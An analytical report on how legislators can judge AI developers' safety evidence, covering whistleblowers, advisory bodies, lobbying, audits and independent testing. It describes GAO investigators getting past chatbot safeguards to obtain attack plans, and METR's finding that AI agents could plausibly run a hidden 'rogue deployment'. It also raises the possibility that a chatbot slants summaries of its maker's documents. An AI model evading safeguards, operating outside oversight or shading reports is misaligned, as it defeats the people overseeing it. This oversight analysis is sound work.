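Employees can tell a committee which records exist. Congress lacked that information before the MAX crashes. Employees can also describe meetings they attended, tests they ran and warnings they gave. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, emailed his superiors in June 2018 to urge them to stop production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. The email showed the House committee that Boeing had received the warning before either crash, but not that factory defects caused the crashes. The official investigations concentrated on MCAS and the sensors.

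Similar limits apply to AI researchers. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the New York council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. Coxon's work may well have informed that forecast, but neither former employees nor current executives can verify predictions about whether humanity will keep control. Testimony that a particular test failed on a particular date would be easier to check. Former employees' testimony also goes out of date, because a witness who left two years ago has not seen the safeguards on this year's models.

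Former employees who speak publicly may be unusually worried, while those who stay have salaries and shares to protect. One of the few available figures on how many staff are concerned comes from Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Wang and 1,385 others signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of staff at the leading developers. The concern therefore extends well beyond a handful of people, but the petition doesn't show what the rest of the staff think.

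Speaking out can cost employees money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who testified in New York and whom the Commons committee also called as a witness, refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024. He expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later dropped its threat to take them. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, MPs heard that contracts and financial pressure still discourage staff from raising concerns, and the committee counted weak protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in British safeguards.

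Menin invited current and former employees to come forward on the record or confidentially, as Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. A confidential source takes less risk, but the company cannot answer an accusation it has not heard, and the public cannot judge the accuser. A committee can avoid much of this problem by using the tip to request a specific record and relying on that record instead.

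OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026, shortly before the Commons hearing, shows how hard it can be to judge a dispute between a developer and its staff. The three were Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he reported that OpenAI had blamed the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni thought OpenAI was implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety committee that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to Global News'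 *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

*Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's account that an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. The company said the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their letter, but did not publicly specify how. It also said that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns and that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

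Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in less critical employees. Silicon reported in *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* that OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers in 2024 for alleged leaks, but two disputed cases do not establish a pattern. To test the accounts, a committee would want the researchers' messages to METR, the policy in force when they sent them, the investigation file, and records of how OpenAI treated other staff who shared similar material. The three researchers fear that the firings have already made their former colleagues less willing to speak.

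### Why companies withhold records

Developers' reasons for not publishing test questions and training methods also apply to internal records. For example, a report on how a model escaped its sandbox may help someone repeat the attack. Logs can also contain users' medical questions, private code and company secrets. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which protects the people it dismisses as well as the company.

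Companies also cannot be sure that a legislature will keep their secrets. In 2018 a Commons committee forced a visiting American businessman to hand over internal Facebook documents that he had obtained by suing the company. The committee published about 250 pages, even though a California court had sealed the documents. Facebook objected that its opponent had selected them to present only one side. That was a good reason to treat the evidence with caution, though Facebook could have released the rest.

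A committee can reduce these risks without dropping its request. It can sign a confidentiality agreement, as Hawley offered to do, send staff to read sensitive files on the company's premises, or accept redactions with a list of what the company removed and why. It can also ask for a random sample of logs with users' names removed, as long as someone other than the developer draws the sample. Security and privacy are much weaker reasons for withholding how many times a developer ran a test, when its leaders saw the results, or whether anyone advised against the release.

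## Who explains the documents to lawmakers, and whom should they believe?

A committee that obtains a developer's records still needs someone to interpret them. Legislators usually turn to an expert intermediary, a person or body that explains technical material to them. Intermediaries differ in what they can see, whom they have to please and how fast they can answer. The speeds below are approximate.

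| Intermediary | What they can see | Whom they answer to | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee staff | Public documents, and records the committee requests or subpoenas | The chair or the senior minority member | Hours to weeks |
| Congressional Research Service | Mostly public documents | Congress as a whole | Days to weeks |
| GAO's technology team | Federal agencies' records, and what companies volunteer | Congress, often through a committee | Often a year or more for a full study |
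| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) | Public documents, and interviews with specialists | A board of MPs, peers and outside experts | Months for a short briefing |
| Placed fellows | Whatever the host office sees | The host office, though an outside body usually pays them | Hours to days |
| Academics | Public models and papers, and any access a developer grants | Universities, journals and funders | Days for a comment, months for a study |
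| Advocacy groups | Public documents and leaks | Members and donors | Hours to days |
| Company lobbyists | Whatever their employer shares with them | Their employer | Hours |

Public bodies that advise lawmakers have little stake in whether a system card is right, but they can rarely see more of the evidence than a journalist can. The US Government Accountability Office's rights to records mainly cover federal agencies, not private companies. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology asks outside specialists to review its briefings before publication, and an MP can learn from them how developers test models. But a briefing takes months to write, so it won't cover a system card published last week. A developer's lobbyist can answer questions about that card sooner, because they can phone the engineer who ran the test.

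Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that legislators need a broker to help them understand "what they're not being told", and Congress used to employ one.

### The office Congress closed

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. In its last decade it had up to 143 employees and relied heavily on outside contractors. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) counts about 750 publications over the agency's lifetime. OTA analysed policy options but did not recommend any.

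Congressional readers seem to have valued the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* cites a 1990 survey in which half of congressional staff called OTA "very" useful and none called it "not useful". After someone mailed anthrax to the Senate in 2001, members at a hearing cited a 1993 OTA report on biological weapons, even though the office had closed more than five years earlier.

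Critics called OTA slow, biased and redundant. Its studies generally took 18 months to two years, so some arrived after Congress had decided. The charge of bias centred on a paper that doubted President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the paper, and they commended it, but Heritage called them unsympathetic to missile defence. In 1995 a new Republican majority ended OTA's funding as part of wider budget cuts. Representative Ron Packard, who led the cuts to Congress's own budget, praised OTA's staff but argued that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could do the same work.

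Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). On 29 October 2026, four House Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill to reopen it as the Congressional Office of Technology. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, any member could request technical help without approval from the office's board, and the office would have to respond within 14 days. The director would publish how many requests the office completed for each party. The office could also borrow scientists from universities and industry for up to a year, with measures to limit conflicts of interest. These provisions address the old complaints about speed and bias fairly directly.

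Money and time are harder problems. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* notes that the bill specifies no funding and that Congress had about two months left to pass it. Supporters most recently asked for $6 million a year, the amount Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying in 2025. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that a modern equivalent of OTA would cost closer to $100 million.

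Opponents can point to GAO, which set up a dedicated technology team in 2019. By September 2025 the team had published nearly 40 technology assessments, along with short explainers such as a two-page one on AI agents. In *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), GAO's chief scientist said the agency could meet "almost any" congressional need in science and technology. But in 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, and its head warned that he would have to cut back its technology work. A separate office would be no safer, since Congress defunded OTA.

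The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology has proposed two cheaper options. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would make GAO's technology team permanent, and the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would give Congress a science and technology adviser with an office. The Federation of American Scientists, whose chief executive endorsed the effort to revive OTA, titled an article on that effort *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). A new office will not last either if members do not bring their questions to it.

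The 14-day deadline is the strongest argument for the bill as a way to help legislators judge safety documents. An 18-month study would probably be out of date when it appeared, but an answer within two weeks could reach a committee before a hearing. The new office could tell legislators if a test was too easy or a comparison was misleading. It would still need a developer's cooperation, or a committee's subpoena, to see the logs.

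### Lobbying as free help

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue that lobbyists mainly give free help to legislators who already agree with them. This help includes policy research, intelligence about what other members are planning, and labour such as drafting an amendment. It lets a legislator's office do more to act on the legislator's opinions, but doesn't change those opinions. Hall and Deardorff found that the common views of lobbying as buying votes or changing minds don't fit the evidence well, because lobbyists concentrate on their allies.

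Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant, because an office has to spend some of its own time to use it. For example, an aide might work 10 hours a week on AI and 30 on everything else, and a lobbyist might offer an hour of help on AI for every hour the aide puts in. Under their equations, an office that is fairly willing to switch between subjects (with an elasticity of substitution of 2) would raise the aide's time on AI to 16 hours. The lobbyist would match those hours, bringing the total work on AI to 32 hours, and the aide would spend six fewer hours on other subjects. If the lobbyist had given the same 16 hours unconditionally, the aide would have moved all 10 AI hours to other subjects, leaving only the lobbyist's 16 hours of work on AI.

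When developers are the main source of expertise, a member who already trusts their safety documents will come to a hearing with well-researched questions and ready-made amendments, while a member who doubts the documents will get much less help, even if everything the lobbyists supplied was true. Checking lobbyists' statements for accuracy would not correct this imbalance. Neither would rules against corruption, since the legislator has done nothing wrong and may sincerely feel helped rather than pressured. Constituents whose problems were further down the aide's list lose out, and they are unlikely to know it.

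Sceptical members have other sources of help. Hall and Deardorff predict that groups with no campaign money will still get access if they bring useful research, and PauseAI UK's work for the parliamentarians who criticised Google fits that prediction. Developers also disagree with each other, so a member who wants binding rules may get help from Anthropic. Hall and Miler (2008) extend the theory to oversight, arguing that lobbyists also subsidise legislators who challenge government agencies. If Congress created an AI regulator, developers could subsidise the legislators who challenge it.

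Hall and Deardorff also expect lobbyists to try to change minds when a legislator has weak views, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. An undecided senator should therefore be more wary of a developer's briefing just before a close vote on an AI bill than when no vote is near. They acknowledge that lobbyists may have a reason to mislead allies who share only some of their aims. For example, a senator and a developer may both want safe AI but disagree about who should decide what is safe.

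### Who pays the fellows?

Fellowship programmes place scientists and engineers in congressional offices, usually for about a year. *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025) describes one such placement. Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher who had worked at NASA, joined Senator Mark Kelly's office in 2023 through the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The job included analysing AI bills, meeting companies, training staff and developing a bill on public understanding of AI. AAAS had 36 congressional fellows for about 90 openings, which left many offices without the fellow they wanted.

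Critics object to who funds the fellows. Politico reported in 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund the group of AI fellows that included Wagstaff. It also reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor had invested in Anthropic, was paying for fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Some critics feared that Horizon's fellows would draw attention away from present harms such as bias and towards hypothetical catastrophes, and would favour rules that suited the leading developers.

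The fellowship programs reply that donors do not choose the fellows or direct their work, and that fellows answer to the offices that host them. This is a good answer to the charge that fellows take instructions from donors, but a weaker one to Hall and Deardorff's concern. A donor who pays only for specialists in one kind of risk changes what Congress has time to work on without instructing anyone. But turning the money down would leave offices more dependent on company briefings. Kosar, who considers the fellowships broadly positive, asked why Congress does not hire such people itself.

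Colleagues may give a fellow's advice the extra credibility they give nonpartisan staff. An office should therefore know who pays each fellow's stipend, and it can ask a fellow who is about to join an AI developer not to work on matters involving that company.

### Choosing between two experts

Even an office with good advisers may hear opposite things from two of them. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman examines how a novice can choose between two experts without relying on the novice's own opinions about the subject. He lists five sources of evidence the novice can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

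A developer might report in its system card that a filter blocks almost all dangerous questions about biology, and call this strong protection. If an outside researcher replies that the test questions were too easy, a lawmaker's aide has to decide whom to believe.

Arguments help most where the aide can check a step personally. Goldman calls such statements exoteric, and those that only a specialist can assess esoteric. The aide can check whether all the questions were in English, if the card gives the languages, but only a specialist can judge whether they resembled a real attacker's. Where the aide cannot follow the dispute, Goldman suggests watching whether each side answers the other's points. If the researcher rebuts each of the developer's points and the developer never addresses the researcher's, the researcher probably knows more. This can fail because a developer may stay silent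 to avoid revealing how to beat the filter. Speed and polish are even poorer guides, since a company can coach its witnesses.

Aides can easily overrate agreement among experts. Suppose an aide gives the developer's claim a 50% chance of being true, and a competent expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. One endorsement should raise the aide's confidence to 80%, and five independent endorsements should raise it to 99.9%. But if the other four experts simply accept the first expert's conclusion, the aide's confidence should stay at 80%. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false.

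Experts on AI often depend on the same company data. If the developer miscounted the dangerous answers, every professor who relied on the published figure will repeat the mistake. Their agreement can still have some value if they check the reasoning. If an aide is 80% confident that one expert's endorsement is correct, agreement from a second expert who accepts 90% of the first one's correct endorsements and 60% of the mistaken ones would raise that confidence to about 86%. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's rule about experts who are not independent does not always hold. One reason to doubt the rule is that a specialist may have chosen carefully whom to follow, and that choice is evidence. An aide can ask each supporter of the card what else they looked at.

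**Credentials** are a form of agreement too, because a degree shows that earlier experts thought its holder had mastered the field. They help lawmakers exclude people who know nothing about the subject, but both sides of this dispute may have doctorates. A doctorate in machine learning is also little help in judging whether an AI model's answer would let someone grow a pathogen. Many of the people with the most relevant experience gained it at a developer, so they may have a conflict of interest.

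**Interests** are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of cancer drug studies, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may have chosen to fund studies of their more promising drugs. In the dispute over the filter, the developer wants to sell the model, while the researcher may want publicity, a grant or work from a competitor. Goldman also warns that a whole field can share a bias. When the danger looks serious, AI safety researchers may attract more funding, and developers' staff may own shares that would lose value. If both sides have something to gain, lawmakers cannot tell from their interests alone which is right.

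Goldman thinks **track record** may be the best of the five, because anyone may later be able to easily check a claim that only an expert can assess today. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens. The aide could look up what both sides predicted about earlier filters and whether outsiders then broke them. If neither side has made such predictions, the aide could ask for one now, such as whether independent testers will get past the filter within six months.

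A record of avoiding disaster is much less informative. If each release carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, a developer would still have a 59% chance of getting through five releases without one. If that happened, a researcher who had predicted a catastrophe each time would have been wrong five times, even though the risk was real.

Goldman thinks the novice's position is often daunting but not hopeless. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether his approach can reliably lead a novice to a better-justified judgement. The filter example partly supports that view, because several of the tests require knowledge the aide may lack, such as which experts are really independent. But the aide in that example can still make progress by asking for evidence that does not come from the developer.

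### Chatbots as advisers

In the summer of 2026 an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed a summary of an amendment with the words "Claude responded" still in it. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, an August Washington Post article published in the Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that both chambers had approved Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work and the House had also approved Claude. One subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write members' questions. House rules forbid staff to give chatbots constituents' personal information or to let chatbots finalise legislation, but most staff the Post interviewed did not know the rules.

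The companies that make these chatbots are among those Congress is trying to oversee. An aide preparing to question Anthropic could ask Claude which parts of Anthropic's system card matter most. Claude may answer fairly, but if it left out an awkward result, the aide would have little chance of noticing. In 2025 a Senate committee aide told the Washington Examiner about using ChatGPT to summarise agency reports of 40 or 50 pages and turning to the full report "if something jumps out". This method fails if the summary omits something important.

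Staff told the Post that chatbots occasionally invent bills, but the article gives no error rate, and neither chamber appears to have published one. The closest measurement comes from Australia, where the securities regulator tested AI summaries of submissions to a parliamentary inquiry in early 2024. Assessors scored summaries written by staff at 81% and those written by Meta's Llama 2 at 47%. The trial covered only five submissions, and Llama 2 is far behind the models available in 2026, so current chatbots may do much better. The trial also did not test hearing questions or whether a chatbot's answers favor its maker.

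A legislature could test for such favouritism cheaply. Staff could list 30 problems admitted in a system card, ask several chatbots for a two-page summary, and count how many of the problems each summary includes. They could then swap the developers' names and repeat the test many times, since a difference of two or three problems in one run could easily be chance.

The aide would learn only what the developer wrote, even from an accurate summary. If the aide gives three chatbots the same card and all three answer that a safeguard works, the aide still has only the developer's evidence.

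## What do independent tests and audits add?

An expert who explains a system card to a committee still relies on the developer's evidence. A test, audit or investigation by someone other than the developer can produce new evidence. Its value depends on who chose the evaluator, who paid, what the evaluator could see, who set the scope, and who could edit the report before publication.

These details matter because they affect how often a checker passes a safeguard that does not work. In the earlier example, an outside test passed 90% of sound safeguards and 20% of unsound ones, so a pass raised an aide's confidence from 70% to 91%. Suppose the tester hopes for more work from the developer and so passes 60% of the unsound ones. A pass then raises the aide's confidence to only about 78%, although the report may look the same.

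### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested the effect of changing how auditors are chosen and paid. The western Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for 233 of 473 plants, selected at random.

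The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, which no longer chose their own. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and independent engineers re-measured a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors therefore passed 93 of every 100 plants, and at most 41 of those complied. Someone who knew only the overall compliance rate would have given a plant a 41% chance of complying, and a favourable audit should have raised that to 44% at most.

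The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that their earlier errors came from the incentives and not from a lack of skill. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

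Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the re-checks or the central fund. It also had two advantages that an AI audit may lack. An engineer can measure the same chimney again, whereas repeating an AI test requires the same version of the model, the same prompts and the same scoring rules. The regulator could also already punish plants that broke the limits, so the plants had a reason to clean up once the auditors reported honestly.

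An auditor whom a developer selects and pays has the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's old auditors. This may be true of the auditors that six AI companies have promised the White House. AI auditors may give in to developers less often, since some have reputations to protect. But the Gujarat auditors were qualified professionals too, and an aide reading their certificates could not have told which auditors were honest.

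### The Post Office's investigators

Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 post office operators and staff of crimes such as theft and false accounting. The evidence came largely from Horizon, Fujitsu accounting software that showed money missing from their branches. Many of the accused blamed the software, and some asked their MPs for help.

In June 2012 the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, told a group of MPs led by James Arbuthnot that the Post Office had won every prosecution involving Horizon. That was untrue, because juries had acquitted some defendants. Vennells accepted this at a public inquiry in 2024 but said she had not known it when she spoke to the MPs.

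The MPs kept pressing the Post Office, and that summer it hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants. Arbuthnot and the campaigning subpostmasters approved the choice, but the Post Office paid the firm and controlled most of the records. In its interim report of July 2013, Second Sight wrote that it had so far found no "system wide" problems with the software. It had also learned of two bugs that produced wrong figures at 76 branches. The Post Office emphasised the first finding, and so did the responsible minister, Jo Swinson, in the Commons the next day.

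Second Sight then began to examine individual cases and wanted the Post Office's prosecution files. In February 2015 Ian Henderson, one of its two lead investigators, told the Commons business committee that the Post Office was withholding those files. Vennells gave evidence at the same session. A few days earlier, she had asked colleagues by email whether anyone could get into the branch accounts remotely, and added, "I need to say no it is not possible".

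The next month the Post Office ended Second Sight's contract, shortly before the firm was due to complete its second report. In that report, Second Sight concluded that the Post Office had often failed to find the cause of a shortfall before taking legal action.

Only a court got much further. In a case brought by 555 subpostmasters, the High Court found in December 2019 that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", that bugs could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. Second Sight could only ask for information, while the High Court judge could order the Post Office and Fujitsu to disclose documents and could hear their witnesses under cross-examination.

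The MPs had secured a say in choosing the investigators, but not a guarantee of access or a rule against dismissing them early. If a developer tells a committee that an outside reviewer found no evidence of a serious problem, the committee should ask what the reviewer asked for and did not receive. Even a restricted investigation can be useful. After the interim report, a barrister advising the Post Office warned it that Fujitsu's expert witness had failed to disclose known bugs, and the Post Office largely stopped prosecuting people on Horizon evidence. It did not tell people already convicted about the warning until years later.

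### GAO's covert tests

Covert testing does not depend on access that the tested organization can refuse or withdraw. GAO's *Use of Covert Testing to Identify Security Vulnerabilities* (2007) describes a team, created in 2005, that secretly tests federal agencies at Congress's request. Asking AI companies for information was less productive. GAO's 2024 study, *Generative AI Training Development and Deployment Considerations*, reports that developers gave GAO no detailed information about their training data beyond general descriptions in model cards and similar documents.

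Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior minority member of the Joint Economic Committee, asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI tools to harm national security and the economy. GAO responded with *Artificial Intelligence*, a report dated 16 October 2026 and released on 18 November. It used surveys and web traffic to pick four of the most used US platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok). According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a mass-casualty scenario and the other two to a scenario about economic damage from an attack on the electrical grid.

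GAO ran the tests in spring 2026 without telling the companies. All four platforms at times refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. Investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. They then checked the information through their own research, surveillance of sites and interviews with experts, and judged the resulting plans largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* adds that the material contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps, and that investigators did not test every instruction.

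These tests do very well on most of the questions about independence. Congress pays GAO, a senator chose the subject, and GAO designed the tests. The companies could comment on the report but could not change its findings. GAO used ordinary paid accounts, so it tested the products as customers get them, with the filters on. OpenAI did not do this in its published jailbreak tests of Astra.

The results are strong evidence that a determined person could get dangerous help from these products, but GAO made only one attempt per platform, so they are weak evidence of how often such a person would succeed. The four results together are more informative, because if each platform resisted half of all attempts, all four would fail in only about 6% of such exercises. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the trials were too few for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between platforms.

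The failure rate also depends on what one counts. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to the investigators and thought that three, less than 1%, fell short of its policies. GAO counted whether investigators got what they wanted, and by that measure ChatGPT failed its only test. Both figures can be accurate, but GAO's is closer to what a legislator worries about, since an attacker can ignore hundreds of refusals. A company similarly told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third drew harmless answers, a third refusals and the rest safer alternatives. Kevin Walsh of GAO called this "almost showing off their safeguards", FedScoop reports, but added that the safeguards had not worked in every instance.

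Anthropic's best objection was that GAO did not measure what the investigators could have done without AI. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, and its summary describes AI's advantage as speed, with the work taking hours instead of weeks or months. But nobody timed the work without AI, and GAO told Anthropic that measuring any gain in speed was outside the investigation's scope. To measure it, GAO could randomly assign people to do the same task with either chatbots or only a search engine, and have experts score the results without knowing which group produced them.

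OpenAI asked GAO to make clear which details came from ChatGPT and which from investigators, outside research or GAO's own analysis. MeriTalk confirms that the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience. GAO referred OpenAI to its description of the methods and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. That is enough to show that the safeguards failed, but not to support Hassan's statement that a terrorist could log on and "walk away with a concrete playbook" within 12 hours, because most terrorists lack the training of federal investigators. GAO itself warns that the time could vary with the user's experience.

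All four companies replied that their products had improved since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, also argued that paid American accounts like GAO's pose less risk than free or foreign ones, so it moderates them differently. OpenAI replayed GAO's requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported more refusals and safer answers. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and it used only the old requests. A real attacker whose prompts stop working will write new ones, so GAO would have to try new prompts on the new model to learn whether it is harder to beat.

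GAO did not publish its prompts, its methods of getting past the safeguards, or the names of the platforms behind each set of results. Withholding the prompts and methods is sensible because criminals could use them. But without these details, outsiders cannot repeat the tests, and a legislator who reads the report beside Claude's system card cannot tell which results are Claude's. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* describes how even Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and fix its safeguards. A committee could ask GAO for the platform names and the records in confidence.

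The best opportunity may come early in 2027. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reports that Hassan will chair the Senate homeland security committee in the new Congress and is already preparing hearings on AI. Testing all four platforms again before those hearings, with the same scenario and several attempts on each, would remove most of the statistical objections.

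### Evaluators inside the companies

GAO could test only what any customer can buy. METR, the nonprofit that tested Mythos 5.2 and investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI, has seen much more. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information such as how the companies used those models themselves. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that AI agents in use at these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" and had a motive to do so. In a rogue deployment, agents keep operating on their own without anyone knowing.

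METR did not conclude that this had happened, and "plausibly" is a judgement that readers cannot verify. The report is still valuable to legislators because it covers models the public could not use. One team also studied all four companies, whereas in a system card each developer describes its own models using its own methods. The conclusion is unwelcome to the companies that granted the access, so they are unlikely to have paid for or influenced it.

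METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, although developers give it free access and tokens (credits for running their models), according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It relies on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy.

Choice and access are harder problems. METR lists 15 evaluations of particular models since 2023 and carried out 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish their models' weights. For closed models, METR has mostly depended on an invitation, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite it again. METR may therefore feel some of the pressure that Gujarat's auditors felt, even though it is a nonprofit and takes no fee. The best evidence that it resists this pressure is that it still publishes findings the developers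 would probably prefer to avoid.

The terms of independent evaluations can vary widely even between the same evaluator and company, as three METR publications about Anthropic from autumn 2026 show. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it altogether, but did neither. The reviewers made some minor changes in response to the company's comments but kept all their conclusions.

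Anthropic deserves credit for that, but readers know it only because Anthropic allowed the review to appear. If a company vetoed an unfavourable review, the public might never learn that it existed. Jurkovic and colleagues also call their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only a developer's report can judge whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but they have to take the evidence on trust.

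For the other two publications, both dated 5 November, METR had much better access. It studied internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed employees. Anthropic could redact confidential material, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers speed up.

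METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI's help with the research. By one comparison, Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's staff disagreed among themselves about some of the estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

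A legislator cannot check the doubling without the redacted evidence, so believing it means trusting METR's judgement. But METR had the right to disclose redactions and used it to list the important evidence it had to leave out, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. A committee could use the list to ask Anthropic for particular items in confidence.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) partly contradicted the company. METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's securities filing about its research threshold came five days later. The timing shows that an outside reviewer with access could raise a serious doubt about a threshold before the developer announced any change of position.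 It does not prove that METR was right about the July models, because the filing relied on future models.

### Government testers

Governments have evaluators too. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release and helps companies strengthen their safeguards, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The main American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce.

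| Body | Who funds it | What it can examine | How it gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, with free model access from developers | Unreleased models, internal data and staff | Mostly by agreement with the developer |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Released and unreleased models, and some safeguards | By agreement with the developer |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The US government | Released and unreleased models | By agreement with the developer |
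| GAO, in its covert tests | Congress | Products on sale | By opening an account |

Government institutes do not have to raise donations, and they can consult people whom a nonprofit usually cannot. The British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists, who know which technical details would help an attacker. Developers also give government institutes material that customers never see. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 OpenAI gave the British institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, and access to its internal monitoring models. Testers can use the models without guardrails to learn what the models can do, and the prototypes to learn how much the safeguards prevent.

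A close working relationship also has drawbacks. Testers who privately help a company fix a flaw make the product safer, but legislators may never hear about the flaw or how long it existed. Governments also have their own interests, such as attracting AI investment, so a publicly funded tester may not be neutral. The British institute's director told MPs that the institute cannot block a release.

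For lawmakers, the larger problem with government testing may be that they cannot see it. On 5 May 2026 the Department of Commerce announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models before release for government scientists to test. Rozen and Godoy, in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*, describe this as an expansion of an existing programme. Within a week, the department had removed the details of the agreements from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The removal left legislators with less information about what the companies had agreed to, though it does not show that the testing stopped. Senators have also written letters about a White House framework that the administration had not published. Lawmakers cannot tell what it means for a model to pass a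 government test if they do not have the rules for that test.

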